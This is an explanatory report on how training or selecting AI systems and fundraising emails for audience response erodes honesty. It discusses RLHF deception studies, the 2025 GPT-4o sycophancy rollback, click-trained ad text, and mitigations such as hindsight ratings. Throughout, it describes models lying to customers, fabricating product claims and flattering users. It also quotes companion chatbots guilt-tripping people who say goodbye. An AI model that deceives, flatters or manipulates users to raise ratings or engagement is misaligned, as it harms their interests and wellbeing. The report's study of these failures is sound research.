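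In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the setup. Carroll had also co-led the experiment with susceptible users. The stories ran to about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the code cut them to a small fraction of that before the model saw them. In 86–88% of cases, what remained didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The scoring model didn't see the story, so it couldn't reward an answer for being correct.

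Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one version of the story task with a newer model and these problems fixed. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less correct. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. Wen told them that the missing information reflected realistic limits on human judges, but they point out that the original paper never mentions it.

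Correct answers beat incorrect ones once the scoring model and the answering model could both see the evidence. They couldn't both see it in the original experiment, which makes that experiment weak evidence about normal RLHF but more relevant to fundraising email, where donors can't check a matching offer either.

Hiding the evidence from the scoring model allows dishonesty to grow but doesn't always cause it. When Chandna and colleagues gave the newer model the shortened stories and again hid them from the scoring model, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose.

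### Newer models and contrary results

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports the clearest contrary result. It had 18 models act as a customer service agent whose company would save money by denying customers something they were owed, such as a refund. Before each conversation, the researchers checked that the model knew what the customer was owed, so that they wouldn't mistake ignorance for lying.

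Given a commercial incentive but no instruction to lie, the models lied in about a quarter of conversations on average. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of its conversations.

The researchers then trained a few open models further. Rewarding outcomes that favored the company didn't significantly increase lying, while training for honesty reduced it. These training runs were small, so they could have missed a modest increase. None of them rewarded models for what customers responded to.

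The models also lied to trusting and suspicious customers at about the same rate, but 58% of lies succeeded with customers who began with high trust, compared with 18% with those who began with low trust. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, by contrast, the model had received feedback from both kinds of user and learned to treat them differently. Whether a model singles people out may therefore depend on whether it was trained on their responses.

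Competition can also inflate claims without a reward designed to encourage it. In *Toolflation* (2026), models acted as sellers of online software tools and were told only to compete. With every model tested, the sellers came to promise more in their descriptions than the tools delivered. With one model, the claims became so inflated that buyers chose tools by their position in the list.

Telling models to be honest doesn't reliably prevent this. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tried six wordings of an honesty instruction on models acting as merchants. Under pressure to win sales, the models still fabricated product details in 43–93% of cases. El and Zou's models had also been told to stay faithful to their sources.

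None of these experiments trained a leading 2026 model on an audience's reactions and reported how its honesty changed. The low rates for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 suggest that such models would behave better at the start of this training, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct also behaved well before Williams and colleagues trained it. Wei and colleagues cite a July 2026 test in which a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, used dishonest tactics to get better prices from suppliers in a simulated business.

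### Separating selection from intent

No writer in the experiments earned a commission or faced an election, which removes most of the human motives that make campaign emails hard to interpret. The untrained and trained models received the same instructions, so an increase in false claims must come from the training or from chance.

The best-of-12 method used by Hackenburg and colleagues isolates the effect of selection even more cleanly. The same Llama models wrote the replies with and without it, so their drafts were equally accurate on average. Choosing the replies expected to be most persuasive still made the conversations less accurate. A campaign that selected emails this way could also end up sending less accurate ones, even if its writers remained as honest as before.

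Language models learn from human writing, which includes plenty of exaggerated advertising and political spin. They could therefore already make false claims in that style, and selection for audience response made such claims more common.

Moloch's Bargain would be more convincing with a control group of models trained on drafts picked at random. El and Zou compared their trained models with untrained ones, but training can change honesty for reasons unrelated to what the audience preferred, as the 4.9-point rise in accuracy among Hackenburg's imitating models shows. The added control would show how much of the increase in misconduct came from following the audience.

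El and Zou could also test whether the audience favored less honest drafts without more training. They had both drafts for each product, candidate and article, along with the audience's choice, so they could count how often the less honest draft won. If 5% of drafts contained an invented number, about 97 of the 1,024 pairs would have an invented number in only one draft. That would be enough to detect a strong preference for invented numbers, but not a weak one.

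## AI systems already shaped by user behavior

Outside these experiments, companies have trained and selected products based on how people respond to them, and a few have described the results. The best-documented case is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

### The GPT-4o update

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users complained almost immediately that the chatbot praised everything. One user jokingly pitched a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, and ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. A model's tendency to tell users what pleases them instead of what is accurate is called sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we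 missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

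A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal but 3 points higher on user ratings:

ratings count for 20%: 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, so the honest answer wins

ratings count for 30%: 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 3 = +0.2, so the flattering answer wins

These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

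Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, which looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version, based on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI released it because of the good user results and later said this was "the wrong call".

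The A/B test was poorly suited to catching flattery because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which training had also rewarded. If users like being flattered, a more flattering model will do better in both training and the test.

Complaints exposed the problem within two days. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

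### How much return visits counted

OpenAI's accounts mention "usage patterns" only briefly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, give usage patterns a larger role.

 

By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company. Engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

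The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH, a candidate version of the model, was too eager to keep conversations going and to flatter the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway because of its user metrics. User response therefore shaped the release twice. It was a reward signal in training, and OpenAI then used it to choose among the finished candidates, much as a campaign chooses among drafts of an email.

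OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that return visits show "ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is partly right, but people come back to a tool that flatters them as well as to one that works, and a count of visits doesn't distinguish between them. Many conversations also have no right answer that a user could check the model against. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that a September 2025 OpenAI analysis found 70% of consumer use had nothing to do with work.

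HH was so blatantly sycophantic that users rejected it in a weekend. OpenAI then rolled back to GG, a version from late March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic. The company kept GG because it was better at math, science and coding than earlier versions, and it remained the default for months.

OpenAI had also relied on user feedback before April. It showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and trained GPT-4o on which ones they preferred. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the personal notes *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Versions trained heavily this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning, but users liked them. Engineers kept using the method in later updates, although some colleagues had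 warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

### The users an average leaves out

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases show how serious the harm can be, but not how often it happens. They also don't show how much of the harm sycophancy caused, since some of these people might have become ill anyway.

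After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. That rate is for a newer and less flattering model, so it doesn't measure what HH or GG did.

An A/B test could miss harm to a small group, such as the susceptible 2% of users in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Even if a new version made all of them return daily, the share of daily users would rise by at most 0.07 percentage points, and the test would count that as an improvement.

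In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use ChatGPT more. But a company that judges its product by usage would count these people among its greatest successes, as a campaign does with an 85-year-old who donates thousands of times.

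GPT-5 flattered users less, and some complained that it was cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman asked employees that December to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and that he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach. One person who had worked on GPT-4o described its effect on daily use as "a 'wow' bump".

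Some people still wanted GPT-4o after its faults were widely known. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI prepared to retire the model in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still chose it every day. Their loyalty means that waiting for users to become disillusioned won't always correct a sycophantic model. It isn't evidence that these users were deceived, because a person can enjoy a warm manner and know what it is.

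### Advertising text trained on clicks

Meta has published the clearest example of a commercial model trained directly on a response metric. The model suggests new versions of ad text to Facebook advertisers, and *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained it to get more clicks.

Advertisers had long tested several human-written texts with the same image and target audience. The researchers used these tests to assemble about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in their text, and marked which ad in each pair had the higher click rate. They trained a reward model to predict the winner, then trained AdLlama, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, to write text that the reward model scored highly.

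The reward model picked the better ad in only about 57% of new pairs, partly because chance affected the click counts. An ad needed at least 2,000 views to be included, which at a click rate of 3.1% gives about 62 clicks. Two equally good ads with that many views would often differ by ten clicks or more. Even so, many training steps using these weak predictions were enough to change what the model wrote.

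Meta then ran an A/B test with 34,849 US advertisers for ten weeks in early 2024. About half got AdLlama, and the rest got a model trained only to imitate good ads. Click rates were 6.7% higher for advertisers with AdLlama, roughly 3.3% against 3.1%. The data are consistent with a gain of anywhere from less than 1% to about 13%. A simpler comparison of total clicks and views gave a larger difference, 3.44% with AdLlama against 3.04% with the other model.

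Jiang and colleagues report no measure of honesty. They discuss how training for clicks might harm creativity, tone and variety, but not whether the ads' claims stayed true. The reward model learned from text and clicks, so it could not distinguish a real discount from an invented one. People click before they have bought or used the product, just as donors give before they can find out whether a match is real.

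As training continued, the text also became irrelevant or repetitive, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. The researchers monitored the scores of a second reward model and asked people to compare samples, then chose a version from before the decline. Those checks could catch bad writing, but both might miss a false claim that was fluently written.

Advertisers were a further check because they knew their products and had to approve each suggestion. They created 18.5% more ad variations with AdLlama, which suggests they liked its text. But advertisers have little reason to reject an exaggeration they like.

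Clicks were also a substitute for purchases, which Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to use but which were too rare to give a clear signal. Small campaigns similarly test opens when they have too few donations to compare. Meta's trial shows that click training works on real people, while *Moloch's Bargain* measured misrepresentation but used simulated customers. Nobody seems to have measured misrepresentation in a trial of click training on real people.

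### Companion chatbots and the moment of leaving

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends, partners or fictional characters. They earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they benefit when people keep talking. One of them, Chai, has explained how it trained its chatbots to keep people talking.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model trained on conversations from a chatbot app. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user answered it and bad if the user stopped or asked for another. The chatbot then wrote several replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one the reward model scored highest. In A/B tests, this method made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the share of users who came back by more than 30%.

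Irvine and colleagues assumed that people talk longer when they find a chatbot captivating. That is reasonable for most of a conversation but fails when a user says goodbye. The chatbot's polite farewell counts as a failure because it usually gets no answer, while a reply that gets one by making the user feel guilty, or angry enough to protest, counts as a success.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers held 200 short conversations on each of six popular apps, with GPT-4o writing the user's side and ending each conversation with a goodbye. Two of the researchers then judged the app's last reply.

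| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The study's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Flourish's rate was zero, which shows that a companion chatbot doesn't have to behave this way. Including it lowers the average across all six apps to 31%.

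The table doesn't show that training for engagement caused the behavior, and De Freitas and colleagues don't identify a cause. Chai, the company known to have used such training, had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. It may have changed its methods since 2023, and the others may train for engagement without publishing anything about it. The replies could also come from developers' instructions, or from romantic fiction in the training data, where characters often beg each other to stay.

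The researchers also tested how the replies affect people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies taken from the audit or modeled on its examples. They could then leave or keep talking. In another, 1,137 people read one of the replies in an imaginary app and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

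| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further time | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

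Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the others, but people didn't stay because they were enjoying themselves. About three-quarters of those who wrote back repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely, including one who reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough."

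Feelings of guilt didn't explain any of the effects, despite the wording of the replies, and the neediest of the five replies kept people chatting for the shortest time. But the participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might react differently.

The curiosity reply kept people in the conversation longest, yet they were no more likely to say they would quit than after a neutral farewell. This is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes that the risk of losing customers later will discourage manipulation, because a company that counted both engagement and lost customers would still choose this reply. The ratings came from people imagining an app, so real users might tire of the reply after hearing it every night. Like an email subject line that withholds information, the reply is a pressure tactic, and it becomes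 deceptive if the chatbot has nothing more to say.

### What people click and what they say they want

Companion apps treat a longer conversation as a sign that the user wanted one. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested a similar assumption in an audit of Twitter published in 2025. They showed users posts from two versions of their feed. Twitter's algorithm ranked one version to get likes, replies and other engagement, and the other showed the newest posts first. The researchers then asked users how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

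The engagement ranking showed people more angry posts and more posts hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm chose for them. The same people judged both feeds, so differences between users can't explain the result.

When the researchers ranked posts by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, but the feed may have leaned further toward opinions users already held. A chatbot trained on stated preferences could have the same problem, since people may sincerely say they want to hear that they are right.

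The audit examined posts written by people, not by a model, and it didn't check whether the posts were true. It is useful here because it measured both how people responded and what they wanted, which OpenAI's and Chai's accounts do not.

### AI-written fundraising messages

Political campaigns began using language models for fundraising soon after ChatGPT appeared. In March 2023, Shane Goldmacher reported in The New York Times that the Democratic Party was testing AI-written first drafts, and that these often did better than messages written by people alone. The party gave no detailed results, so outsiders can't tell how large the tests were or what promises the drafts contained.

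Before the 2024 election, Tech for Campaigns, a group that supports Democratic candidates for state office, reported that AI drafting had raised several times as much money per hour of staff time. That figure mainly reflects how much staff time the drafting took. If a writer finishes an email in a quarter of the time and it raises the same amount, dollars per hour quadruple even though readers respond no differently.

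Other claims come from companies with a financial interest in AI tools. Mike Nellis, who criticized Mothership's tactics, also co-founded Quiller, which sells AI drafting to Democratic campaigns. A tool like this could make honest emails easier to write, or it could give a campaign many more drafts to test. If less honest drafts tend to raise more money, testing 18 drafts instead of four increases the expected loss of honesty per round by about three-quarters, according to the selection formula.

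Nobody seems to have published a randomized comparison from the 2024 or 2026 campaigns that measured both how much money AI-written appeals raised and how accurate they were. There is also no good public evidence that a campaign has trained a model on its own donation results, the way Meta trained one on clicks. Jiang and colleagues say their method could easily be applied next to personalized email campaigns.

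A single campaign would struggle to copy it at full scale. Testing 12 versions a day gives 66 pairs to compare, so collecting 7 million pairs would take about 290 years. The campaign could train a weaker reward model on far less data, and a consulting firm or email platform could pool results from hundreds of clients. Pooling would also spread whatever worked for the least scrupulous clients to all the others.

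### Sycophancy and manipulation in 2026

Newer tests measure sycophancy and manipulation directly. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 conversations each, on subjects such as shopping, life plans and emotional support. A grader scored every conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 kinds of manipulation, for a maximum total of 150.

DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.6-Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 had average manipulation scores above 30, significantly higher than the other nine models. GPT-5.4 scored lower than these four despite having similar general capability, so ability alone doesn't explain manipulation. Sycophantic feedback was among the three most common tactics. None of the 13,000 conversations included a flat denial of facts.

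These scores don't show how the models behave with ordinary users. Each model got a hidden instruction that set its main objective for the conversation, so a high score may partly reflect how closely the model followed that instruction. DeepSeek-V3.2's behavior changed greatly when the researchers altered the instruction. GPT-4o played the user and graded the conversations, though people also scored a sample. The companies have since released newer models, which may score differently.

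Even accurate scores wouldn't show why a model flatters people. It may do so because users rewarded flattery, because paid raters did, because it learned from polite human writing, or simply because it was trained to be friendlier. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues which found that training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less reliable, especially with users who seemed vulnerable.

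Shi and colleagues also studied whether people notice manipulation, by showing 34 participants pairs of chatbot answers, one manipulative and one neutral, in 11 situations. Participants readily spotted fake authority, commercial bias and intrusive questions. They often missed flattery or took it for normal politeness, and a smaller group preferred some manipulative answers because they were comforting or convenient. The sample is too small to show how common these reactions are. But if many users react this way, they will give crude manipulation a thumbs down and subtle manipulation a thumbs up, which is roughly what Yue and colleagues found.

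### What outsiders could check

OpenAI's account of the April update is fairly trustworthy because it embarrassed the company, and employees told the Times much the same story. It establishes that user ratings went into the reward, that a sycophantic model did better in the A/B test, and that the company released it despite testers' doubts. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. To find out, the company could train the same model with and without the ratings and compare how often each version agrees with users who are wrong.

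The company has not published the A/B results either, so outsiders don't know how strongly users preferred HH or how many more came back. The "wow" bump is one unnamed person's description. Political donations are easier to study because Bonica could use public records to find people who had given thousands of times, whereas no public record shows how many hours each person spends with a chatbot.

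The cases that become public are also unusual. Companies publish successes, such as Meta's extra clicks, and explain failures that users have already noticed. A model that became slightly less honest with each update might never cause a scandal, and a company could train on user feedback for years without harm and have no reason to write about it.

Meta's trial produced about 640,000 ad variations, and staff could check a random sample from each model against the advertisers' own product pages. If AdLlama's ads contained more false claims, its training would probably be the cause, because the trial used random assignment.

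Outsiders may be able to study Chai without a company's help, because Irvine and colleagues released their models, the anonymized conversations and the labels they trained on. A researcher could find the goodbyes in those conversations and test whether the reward model scores "please don't leave" above a simple farewell.

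## What has been tried to keep response-driven messages honest

A test that counts only responses will keep favoring any false claim that people respond to. Preventing this requires keeping the claim out of the test or changing what the test counts. In fundraising, the main checks have been laws, prosecutions and platform rules that limit what senders may claim. Researchers who train language models have put more work into changing what training rewards.

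### What federal law forbids

Federal election law, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority*, forbids anyone to ask for money by falsely claiming to act for a candidate or party, as a stranger would by sending fundraising emails in Trump's name. A campaign doesn't break this rule if it invents a matching donor but writes in its own name.

*Political Parasites* (2023), a report from the Office of Congresswoman Katie Porter, points out that the rule also doesn't stop a PAC from posing as another PAC. The ban on false solicitations applies to everyone, although the report says the law covers only candidates and their staff. That limit is in a neighboring provision about damaging an opponent. In 2024 the FEC again asked Congress to broaden the law on misrepresentation and to prohibit fraudulent PAC practices.

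The commission has also clarified that the existing ban covers impersonation with AI, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. But the ban still would not cover an AI-written email that falsely promised to match donations if the campaign sent it in its own name.

Commercial advertisers face a broader standard. In Frankfurt Kurnit's *45's Fundraising Appeals*, an advertising lawyer examines a Trump email that promised "ALL GIFTS 1000%-MATCHED" and explains that an advertising claim may count as false if it misleads as few as 20% of its audience. An invented match could count as false under that standard, because it misleads everyone who believes it. But the standard might not cover a message that misleads only one in 200 readers, even if those readers give most of the money.

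### The "5x" prosecution

Prosecutors can also use the wire fraud law, which covers lies told electronically to get people's money. They used it against James Kyle Bell, the Nevada man whose PACs promised to match gifts five times over. Bell pleaded guilty to one count in May 2021. His PACs had taken in at least $346,000, according to *Nevada Man Pleads Guilty to Election Fundraising Scam*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. A judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison that December, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported.

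The case attracted attention because prosecutors listed the "5x" promise among Bell's "material misrepresentations". In Axios' *DOJ signals scrutiny of popular fundraising gimmick*, the campaign finance lawyer Brett Kappel said this put fundraisers "on notice" that the tactic could violate fraud law. The law firm Wiley Rein gave PACs a similar warning in *Playing with (PAC) Matches* (2021).

But Bell lied about much more than matching. He diverted almost all the money to himself, reported campaign spending that never took place, and applied for more than $1.6 million in pandemic loans for shell companies. Prosecutors also charged the operator of the Conservative Majority Fund with wire fraud. The fund raised almost $10 million and gave $48,400 to candidates and political committees, according to Porter's office. Neither case shows that prosecutors would charge a campaign that spends its donations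 on the election and lies only about the match. Because Bell pleaded guilty, no trial court had to decide whether a false matching claim is enough for a conviction.

The warning had little visible effect on the most prominent sender, Trump's joint committee, which was still promising 1,000% matches in August 2022. Even a severe penalty does little if prosecutors rarely impose it. If a false match brought in an extra $50,000 and prosecutors caught one such campaign in 1,000, the penalty would have to be $50 million to cancel the average gain.

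### Limits on pre-ticked donations

After the 2021 reports about Trump's donation pages, the FEC's three Republican and three Democratic commissioners voted unanimously to ask Congress to ban pre-ticked boxes for recurring donations. They wanted committees to get a donor's "affirmative consent", according to The Hill's *FEC calls for ban on default recurring donation boxes*. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Campaign Fundraising Tactic Enters Congressional Spotlight*, the commission said that people who didn't remember agreeing to repeated charges "regularly contacted" it.

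In 2024, the FEC was still asking Congress to act on recurring donations. A later House bill, H.R. 4511, would establish that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not consent, according to the text on congress.wiki.

One complaint to the FEC shows how little protection donors had in the meantime. A family objected to $6,712.99 in recurring donations charged to their mother's credit card between May 2020 and April 2021. WinRed refunded $1,220 and told them to ask the committees for the rest. It also argued that the complaint didn't allege any violation of election law.

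A consent rule, which requires donors to tick the recurring-gift box themselves, would improve the response metric. Donors may simply overlook a box that starts out ticked, so a recurring gift is much better evidence that the donor wanted to give if they had to opt in. A campaign could keep choosing the page that raises the most money and would have less to gain from confusing people.

### ActBlue's rules on matching

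ActBlue's rules go further than federal law. ActBlue tightened them in August 2025, after consultants accused it of doing too little about deceptive fundraising. The current policy, last updated in March 2026, bars false or unsubstantiated claims in texts and emails. It explicitly bans fake voting records, expiring memberships that don't exist and "unverified matching programs". Anyone who advertises a match must be able to give ActBlue documentation on request.

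ActBlue's *Our Progress on Account Use Policy Enforcement*, published in November 2025, adds that organizations may not use grassroots donations to "match" other grassroots donations. If a PAC uses one supporter's $25 to "match" another's, the second gift hasn't brought in anything extra. The March 2026 policy doesn't repeat this ban, but it allows ActBlue to act against groups that violate its public guidelines.

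The policy doesn't specify what documentation is enough. A bank record would show that a rich donor paid, but only an agreement could show that the payment depended on small gifts.

The policy also does not restrict most pressure tactics. ActBlue investigates excessive or aggressive requests only after repeated complaints, so an email that begs for money or predicts disaster can stay within the rules.

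Josh Nelson, who runs the advertising platform Civic Shout and helped organize a letter demanding reform, told supporters on LinkedIn that ActBlue's new rules fell short of the letter's demands. He still thought they could protect many donors if ActBlue enforced them strictly, according to Campaigns & Elections' *ActBlue Rolls Out Policy Changes to Crack Down on ‘Bad Actors’*.

ActBlue has reported its enforcement in that November post and three later ones: *Protecting the Movement* (2026), *Reinforcing Trust* (2026) and *Building Trust with Clarity* (2026).

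| Period | Removed | Brought into compliance | Monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to November 2025 | 16 | 44 | 96 |
| November 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | 27 | 24 | 72 |
| Second-quarter update, 2026 | 7 | 18 | 84 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 9 | 57 | 82 |

That is at most 59 removals, because the last two periods may overlap. ActBlue also turned away 63 organizations between August 2025 and its first-quarter update.

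ActBlue said in August 2025 that it had already removed "dozens" of groups that year under the old rules, so these numbers don't show that the new rules made enforcement stricter. The updates don't name the removed groups, so outsiders can't check how many of Bonica's 145 spam PACs are among them. The most common reason for the first 16 removals was how the PACs used donations, not what their messages promised.

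### Whether the messages changed

ActBlue's best evidence of a change is that organizations created 92% fewer new matching forms in the two weeks after the November 2025 election than the average in previous cycles. A drop that large probably reflects some real change, but the figure is ActBlue's own, covers only two weeks, and counts donation forms rather than messages. A sender could still promise a match in an email and link to an ordinary form.

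Some senders may have switched to other claims. In October 2025, two months after the new rules, the Democrats' Senate committee was still warning of a "last chance" to update a membership. Whether this broke the rules depends on whether the membership existed. In early 2026 ActBlue published standards that require a membership to offer something real, such as events or exclusive content. That August it said donors faced more appeals and more "bad actors" than at any time since the policy changed, though an approaching election would increase both anyway.

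A collection of emails like Princeton's would be a much better test of ActBlue's rules. Researchers could count promised matches, expiring memberships and fake deadlines before and after August 2025, among senders that use ActBlue and those that use WinRed. If promised matches fell only among ActBlue's users, the rules probably helped. If false memberships rose at the same time, some senders had probably switched tactics.

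In 2026 ActBlue also began adding badges to donation forms to show whether the money goes to a candidate, an official party group or a PAC. The sender can't write its own badge, so donors don't have to rely on the sender for this information.

ActBlue could add a "verified match" badge so that donors could tell a real matching offer from a false one before giving. The honest offer could then win an ordinary A/B test. For now, ActBlue asks for proof of a match only when it chooses to, and donors don't see the result.

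### WinRed and the limits of platform rules

The main public criticism of WinRed concerns repeated charges and refunds. Raskin, Garcia and Morelle (2026), the leading Democrats on three House committees, wrote that the Federal Trade Commission received more than 800 consumer complaints about WinRed between January 2022 and June 2024. That was nearly seven times as many as it received about ActBlue.

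According to ActBlue's *While Republicans Cry Foul, Their Own Fundraising Platform Has Real Answers* (2026), WinRed processed about half as many contributions as ActBlue. If this figure and the complaint figure are right and cover similar periods, WinRed received nearly 14 times as many complaints per contribution. But both figures come from WinRed's opponents, and news coverage may have encouraged people to complain.

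ActBlue also says that WinRed keeps its processing fee when it refunds a gift and gives donors only 60 days to ask for a refund. Under such a deadline, donors who noticed the charges too late would lose their money, and the campaign would not see them in its refund rate.

WinRed's defense in *The Facts the NYT Ignored* was that it used the same tools Democrats had used for more than a decade.

None of these documents shows whether WinRed requires proof of a match. *'A New Normal'* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that House Democrats asked the company in June 2026 for its fraud prevention policies and an interview with its chief executive. They couldn't enforce the request while in the minority, but they take control of the House in January 2027. Meanwhile, three congressional panels and the Justice Department investigated ActBlue, mostly over foreign donations and donor fraud rather than false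 claims in emails.

The partisan split makes platform rules harder to enforce. A group that loses access to ActBlue may find another processor. Greenwood reports that some Democrats have begun using alternatives such as GoodChange and Oath, though they are doing so as protection against the investigations. A platform also loses fees if its strict rules drive customers away.

Spam filters are an outside check that neither party controls, but they mostly respond to how a message was sent, so a properly sent lie can get through. They also became a political issue in 2025, when the FTC's chairman wrote to Google's chief executive asking why Gmail was blocking Republican messages, Krebs on Security reported.

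### Judging answers after the consequences are known

Rules like ActBlue's still let campaigns optimize for response, but a developer training a language model can change what the model is trained to optimize, for example by asking people to rate an answer after they learn how its advice turned out.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this approach, which they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their starting point is that someone who rates advice immediately has to predict its results, and the advice itself influences the prediction:

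immediate rating = how good the user expects the result to be after hearing the chatbot

hindsight rating = how good the result looks once the user sees what happened

A chatbot that makes the user too optimistic can raise its immediate rating but not its hindsight rating, as long as the results don't depend on what it claimed.

Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate the results of people's decisions, because waiting for real results would be slow and letting people make bad decisions to train a chatbot would be unethical. The simulation may contain mistakes, but it isn't given the chatbot's sales talk, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for misleading claims.

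Most of the tests involved shopping. The chatbot saw the prices and features of three products, while the customer knew only some of this and had to ask for the rest. A larger model played the customer, decided whether to buy anything, and compared two conversations. The researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 such comparisons.

They also calculated how good each decision really was. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was:

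true value = cheapest suitable price ÷ price paid

For example, a customer who needs an 8K television and pays $1,000 when an $800 one would do scores 0.8.

When the researchers trained a model on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but true value fell below zero. In one example, the model's answer listed two televisions as having 8K screens when neither did. The answer from the model trained with hindsight correctly stated that none of the options had an 8K screen.

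Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of model on 200 people.

| Measure | Model trained on immediate ratings | Model trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on the first rating would have shown almost no difference between the models and slightly favored the worse one. The second rating clearly favored the better model. The effects are large, but they come from only ten shopping scenarios with answers written in advance, and participants weren't spending their own money.

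The improvement also carried over slightly to other subjects. On a standard test, the model's sycophancy score fell from 0.685 to 0.667 after hindsight training and rose to 0.700 after training on immediate ratings. These differences are small, and much less convincing than the shopping results.

Another limitation of the human study was that people who bought nothing didn't learn anything more before giving their second rating, so they couldn't have marked down a chatbot for talking them out of a product that suited them. A company that trained on such ratings could end up with a chatbot that talks people out of buying too often.

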